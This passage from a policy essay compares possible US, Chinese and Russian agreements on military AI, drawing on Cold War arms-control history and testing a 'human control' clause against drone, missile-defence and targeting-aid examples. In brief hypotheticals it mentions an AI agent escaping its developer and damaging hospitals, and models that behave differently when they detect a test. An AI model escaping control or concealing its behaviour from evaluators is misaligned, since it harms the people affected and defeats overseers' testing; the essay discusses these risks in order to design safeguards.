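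Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes bold joint action very difficult. The agreement had little substance, which also suited both leaders' domestic politics. Americans were increasingly worried about AI, and a dialogue let Trump respond without asking anything of the companies he wanted to win the race. For Xi, discussing the safety of mankind as an equal of the United States was valuable whatever the talks produced, especially after years of American export controls.

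Tradition explains the governments' positions less well. The Party's insistence on commanding the army could explain Xi's phrase about human control, but Bessent used much the same words, and Russia's ethics code asks for state control of strong AI. Older accounts describe Americans as having great faith in engineering, yet in 2026 American engineers were frightened of the machines while politicians trusted them. Nor does tradition explain why Trump wanted AI left as it was in September but spoke of guardrails in November, since neither country's tradition changed in between.

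青原 also offers a cultural theory, claiming that Western countries start from the rights of the individual while developing countries balance individual and public interests, and that they therefore draw different red lines on matters such as autonomous weapons. Johnston warned about drawing this kind of contrast, and the theory does not fit the September agreement, which reads the same in both versions apart from a word or two. A defender of the theory could reply that the agreement says too little for any difference in values to show.

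### Why Russia is not part of it

Russia had a chance to join in on 19 November, when Trump, Xi and Putin met for 90 minutes in the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders (DeCamp, *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines*, 2026). The Pioneer, an Indian newspaper, had said they would discuss Ukraine, Iran and AI (Mithun MK and Fathima Zahra H, *APEC Summit LIVE*, 2026). Their short joint statement mentioned neither the war in Ukraine nor the war in Iran (Global News, *Trump, Xi and Putin reach agreements on oil and nuclear risks*, 2026). It covered nuclear risks, oil, reform of the United Nations and immunity for officials, but not AI (EconoTimes, *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal*, 2026).

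According to CBS News' *Trump, Xi and Putin sit down for a rare 3-way meeting* (2026), Russia said the leaders had reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. So the three could agree on a statement about nuclear weapons, where Russia is an equal. Russia is not an equal in AI, and exchanging warnings about frontier systems requires partners that have such systems. It also mattered that the AI dialogue grew out of trade talks between Washington and Beijing, in which Russia took no part.

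Britain had already left Russia out of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration that mentioned "unintended issues of control". Moscow has shown no clear sign that it minds being excluded. Its AI strategy gives it no reason to ask for a hotline about models that escape human control, and it distrusts rules written by others. No available source reports that Putin asked to join the dialogue, or that Trump or Xi would have refused.

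Russia's absence matters in practice because its developers adapt American and Chinese models for closed military networks. If one of those models behaved dangerously in a Russian headquarters, the company that trained it might be the first to recognise the fault, but the September channel gives Washington and Beijing no way to tell Moscow.

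## What kinds of AI agreement could hold between states that think differently about war?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed many military agreements during the Cold War, although their officers learned different theories of how wars begin and end. The United States and China have signed several since. These agreements help show whether an AI agreement would need shared beliefs about the danger, or only matching interests and a way for each side to check on the other.

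### A telegraph line and rules for ships

The 1963 hotline required the United States and the Soviet Union to share little beyond a fear of accidental war. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, Moscow had already proposed better communications between leaders in 1962, but only as part of a plan for complete disarmament. During the Cuban missile crisis that followed, messages between the leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed that each would keep its end of a telegraph line working at all times and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Washington used the line during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. The two sides later added satellite links and fax machines.

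Neither side needed inspectors, because the next test would reveal a broken line. The agreement was also easy to accept, because it did not oblige a leader to reply or tell the truth.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required more. Soviet and American ships had been bumping into each other, and their aircraft had been making threatening passes. According to FAS's summary of the rules, captains had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and use agreed signals when manoeuvring close by. They could not stage mock attacks or shine lights on the other ship's bridge. The navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

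Naval officers ran the agreement and kept it quiet. David Winkler, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says papers for discussion at the annual meetings were stamped "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY." At one meeting a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. The meetings continued through the early 1980s, when the two countries had suspended their other military contacts, and the navies still held one in Moscow in May 2021. In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He was judging his own service's agreement, but its long survival supports his claim.

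The officers did not have to agree about what a navy is for, because both countries wanted their ships to sail freely and return undamaged, and each captain could see whether the other was following the rules.

### Did Moscow adopt American ideas about missile defence?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the best case for the view that rivals must learn to think alike before they can reach an agreement. American theorists argued that missile defences make a first strike more tempting. A defence that can stop 100 missiles is nearly useless against an attack by 1,000, but if its owner strikes first and destroys 900, it can stop the rest.

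In June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising. Kosygin was "bemused", according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021). The Soviets considered defence moral and offence immoral. Yet five years later Moscow signed a treaty that banned nationwide defences and allowed each country only two sites, with up to 100 launchers at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) concludes that American arguments had convinced the Soviet leaders by 1972.

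Nazarkin (2021), who led the Soviet delegation in later arms talks, partly agrees, writing in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that American reasoning did reach Moscow in the long run. But he also includes an account by his colleague Roland Timerbaev in which each side followed its interests and tried to restrain the other's strength. Washington mainly wanted to limit defences, where Moscow was making progress, while Moscow wanted to limit offensive weapons, where Washington had a huge lead. It took them until May 1971 to agree to some limits on both. Henry Kissinger thought Moscow wanted to stop "the only strategic programme we were actually building". Pennie (1990), in *Analysis of Superpower Nuclear Strategy*, judges that the Soviet leaders probably accepted the treaty as a second choice.

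The American government had not fully adopted the theory either. A *Book Review Roundtable* on Brendan Green's history of the period reports that most American decision-makers in the 1970s doubted that nuclear deterrence was secure. In the 1980s the two sides switched positions on the treaty. The Reagan administration wanted to test space-based defences and argued for a "broad" reading of the treaty that would allow it. *Weighing the Evidence* (Holmes and Weinrod, 1987) also argued for this reading. Moscow defended the text as signed in 1972. Soviet leaders may sincerely have changed their minds about defences, but they also had the most to lose from American ones. Interest explains the reversal as well as the signing, which is all that a shared belief explains.

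The ABM Treaty was workable because satellites could spot radars and launchers, which are large and take years to build. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most early disputes concerned ambiguities, such as what counted as testing a defensive missile, and the American and Soviet governments settled many of them with agreed statements. American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

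### Treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, formalized a shared belief. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons, but the convention has no inspectors or other means of verifying compliance. A state that suspects cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

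Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded their weapons programme. They ran much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not acknowledge the real cause until 1992.

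The United States and the Soviet Union had different interests in the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because he saw little military use for it, while Soviet commanders still valued theirs. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Satellites could not show whether either side was cheating, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. AI poses a similar problem, since the same computers can train a medical model and a targeting model.

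The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty relied on inspectors. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited declared bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one, so inspectors measured the containers leaving the gate and could X-ray them.

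Moscow and Washington did not share a theory of deterrence. Moscow wanted to remove American missiles that could hit Soviet territory within minutes, and NATO wanted to remove the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. Soviet leaders had resisted inspections for decades, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them within three years of taking power. American negotiators had demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. They backed away from that demand in 1987, when Moscow seemed ready to agree, because American agencies and companies did not want Soviet inspectors visiting them. Secrecy was therefore less distinctively Russian and less permanent than an account based on tradition would suggest.

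Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied. By then neither country had the right under the treaty to inspect the other's sites, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

### The collision off Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The American aircraft made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

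The American and Chinese militaries had set up regular talks on this kind of danger in 1998, under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which took much of its language from the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but the talks did not give the American embassy anyone to call. In ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an oral history, the American diplomat Darryl Johnson recalls that almost 12 hours passed before the Foreign Ministry received the ambassador. The ministry then promised access to the crew, but the military on Hainan delayed it.

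Chinese officials were confused as well as secretive. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, later learned at a seminar in Beijing that five different reports had gone from Hainan to the capital, according to The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026). Chinese participants told him that officials had not worked out what to do. Mulvenon notes in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* that many analysts at the time thought the military was controlling what the leadership knew. Blair had warned Beijing about dangerous flying weeks before the collision, and he never found out whether the warning got past the first meeting.

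The two governments also disagreed about whether the American aircraft should have been there. China claims the right to refuse foreign military activity within 200 nautical miles of its coast, but the United States does not accept this. In 2014 and 2015 their defence ministries adopted detailed rules for encounters between ships and between aircraft, many of which dated from 1972, but dangerous encounters continued. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which is critical of the idea, adds that much of the harassment comes from Chinese coastguard and fishing vessels, which rules for navies do not cover.

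Winkler gives two further reasons. Governments now publicise incidents, so an admiral can hardly admit a mistake in private. The Chinese agreements also bind only the defence ministry, which the leadership has several times ordered to break off contact, usually over Taiwan. But the conflict of interests matters more than either reason. Washington wants its surveillance flights to be safe, while Beijing wants them to stop. Both sides can film every encounter, which makes checking easy but cannot make up for their conflicting interests.

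### Four kinds of AI agreement

States could make four kinds of AI agreement. A declaration states a principle, and a communication channel lets officials warn or question each other. A rule of conduct governs how forces must behave when they meet, and a verified limit caps what a state may build and lets other states check compliance. The table shows what the three traditions and current habits make easy or hard.

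| Kind | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Easy while voluntary, though the next president may drop it | Hard if other states wrote it | Easy, since officials like principles that leave room for interpretation |
| Communication channel | Easy for officers used to delegated authority; harder if a company holds the facts | Easy if it connects leaders or general staffs as equals | Hard in the first hours, before the leadership has decided what to say |
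| Rule of conduct | Fits the habit of law and procedure | Has worked at sea since 1972; hard if it limits pressure that doctrine values | Hard if it implies that foreign forces may operate near the coast |
| Verified limit | Congress wants proof, but agencies and companies guard their secrets | Secrecy and dislike of oversight stand in the way, though a leader can overrule both | Secrecy protects a force that has long been the weaker one |

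Declarations are the easiest kind of agreement to sign but the hardest to check, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer studied the evidence before approving a strike. Su and colleagues find that states which agree on human control over nuclear decisions have not said exactly which actions it covers. A declaration can still help officials resist a reckless proposal inside their own government.

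Communication channels are more useful, provided that the other side answers. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks to agree on definitions, share information about risks, set up warning procedures and review incidents. They take the 1998 maritime agreement as a model because it shows that narrow, regular talks can last. Winkler's account of the same agreement is less encouraging, but Godek and Elmgren's plan partly meets his objection, since appointed representatives would lead the talks rather than leaving them to the defence ministries alone.

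If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company early on a Sunday and started to damage American hospitals, a duty officer in Beijing would need permission to admit, before the leadership had met, that the agent was Chinese and out of control. The Party could approve a standard form in advance, so that the officer only had to fill in the model, the time and the networks affected. EconoTimes, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026), reports that, as of the middle of that month, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel they agreed on in September or what would follow an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with "selective sharing", such as discussing incidents that are already public (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, China Daily, 2026). This would suit governments that value secrecy, but it would not give either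 side early warning.

Rules of conduct have a large advantage for AI: they can avoid the argument over definitions. A rule that no vessel may come within 500 metres of a foreign warship without signalling applies whether a person or a program is steering. Radar shows whether the vessel complied, and nobody has to reveal any code. A rule against using AI to attack nuclear command networks would be much harder to enforce, since an intruder can hide or pretend to be someone else. Rules about physical behaviour are therefore the most promising for Russia and the United States. For China and the United States, they would probably work best where neither disputes the other's right to be present.

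Verified limits would do the most to reduce the danger from advanced AI, but they are the furthest from being achieved. Pennie explains that satellites could count missile silos but struggled with cruise missiles, which are small and mobile. AI models are even easier to hide. A model made of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could more easily count the specialised chips in large data centres, which need a lot of power and cooling. But if developers halved the computing power needed for the same result each year, a fixed cap on computing power would, after three years, allow results that originally needed eight times as much.

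Inspecting weapons would be no easier. A drone that needs human permission to fire during an inspection could be changed by a software update that night to fire without it. An inspector who read the code thoroughly enough to rule this out might also learn how to defeat the drone. All three militaries would refuse such access for practical reasons, whatever their traditions. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked in October whether arms control was the right framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, citing different perceptions of risk and a lack of data. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Such exchanges would not impose limits, but both countries need better tests and would have to develop them before they could verify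 a limit.

### One clause, three systems

Suppose the three governments sign a declaration that "humans shall retain control over the use of force". It could apply to these systems:

- **A drone swarm.** One operator sends 200 small drones to search a stretch of coast for an hour and destroy any landing craft by crashing into them.
- **A missile-defence battery.** In automatic mode it fires at incoming missiles while its crew watches and can switch it off.
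- **An AI targeting aid.** It proposes 600 targets in a ten-hour shift. Two officers share the approvals, so each has an average of two minutes per target.

The table infers what each government could claim from the positions it has already taken.

| System | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm | Permitted: a commander exercised judgement by choosing the place, time and type of target, and senior officials approved the weapon | Permitted: limits on area, time and targets are a form of control, and drones that destroy themselves may count as ordnance | Permitted: a person planned the attack and can call it off |
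| Missile-defence battery | Permitted: the crew supervises a defensive weapon | Permitted: an operator can switch it off | Permitted: people can suspend it at any time |
| AI targeting aid | Permitted: it is not a weapon, and officers approve the strikes | Permitted: the official who orders the strike is responsible | Permitted: the commander keeps the final decision |

All three could sign the clause without changing any of these systems.

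Stricter wording would also cause problems. If a person had to approve every target, the swarm and the battery in automatic mode would both break the rule, and the battery's crew might die waiting for approval. The targeting aid would still comply, with an officer spending two minutes on each target. If the rule instead gave an officer ten minutes with the evidence for each target, the 600 approvals would take 100 hours of work, and the army would need ten officers on the shift instead of two. If a person had to be able to stop any attack until impact, the swarm would comply only until someone jammed its radio. No single rule would prohibit the worrying uses while allowing the defensive ones, so a serious agreement would need separate rules for different systems.

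### Does vague wording help?

Vague wording lets governments start cooperating before they have settled every detail. In 1962 American diplomats argued that they did not need to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the hotline, and this avoided a long dispute. Ambiguity can also end a crisis. The Hainan affair ended with a letter in which the American ambassador said his country was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without clearance. Washington maintained that this was not an apology, but language experts advised China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, that "sorry" between governments was one. The crew went home, and each government gave its own public the explanation it needed.

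But the letter concerned a past event, so nobody had to act on its meaning later. A clause about human control has to guide what forces do next. Suppose a Chinese swarm is flying near Taiwan, American ships jam its radio links, and the drones hit a ferry. Beijing could say that people controlled the swarm until the Americans interfered. Washington could reply that a weapon that fails under jamming was never under control. Both would cite the same clause, and Washington could accuse Beijing of breaking the agreement as well as causing the accident.

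In arms control, states have agreed on wording while disagreeing about its meaning. At their summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev wanted to report progress on strategic weapons, so they issued a sentence on the ABM Treaty that each side read differently. Nazarkin calls it a "lip-stick compromise" that solved nothing, and the dispute continued to block the main treaty on strategic weapons. Shared vocabulary can also favour the stronger side. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations kept the language of strategic stability but changed its substance to suit American advantages.

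The deadlock ended in September 1989, when the two sides stopped trying to hide their disagreement. Moscow dropped its demand for a binding American promise to stay in the ABM Treaty, but announced that it would consider itself free to leave START if Washington broke the ABM Treaty. The two countries signed START in July 1991 with the disagreement openly unresolved.

Russia, China and the United States could sign a vaguely worded clause on military AI and each attach a statement of how they would apply it to a swarm, a missile-defence battery and a targeting aid. Each government would then know what to expect from the others before a crisis, without inspections or disclosure of code. Vague wording is useful when regular talks can fill in the gaps, as the ABM Treaty's agreed statements did, but dangerous when governments treat the agreement as finished. The main obstacle is that all three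 have deliberately kept their terms vague.
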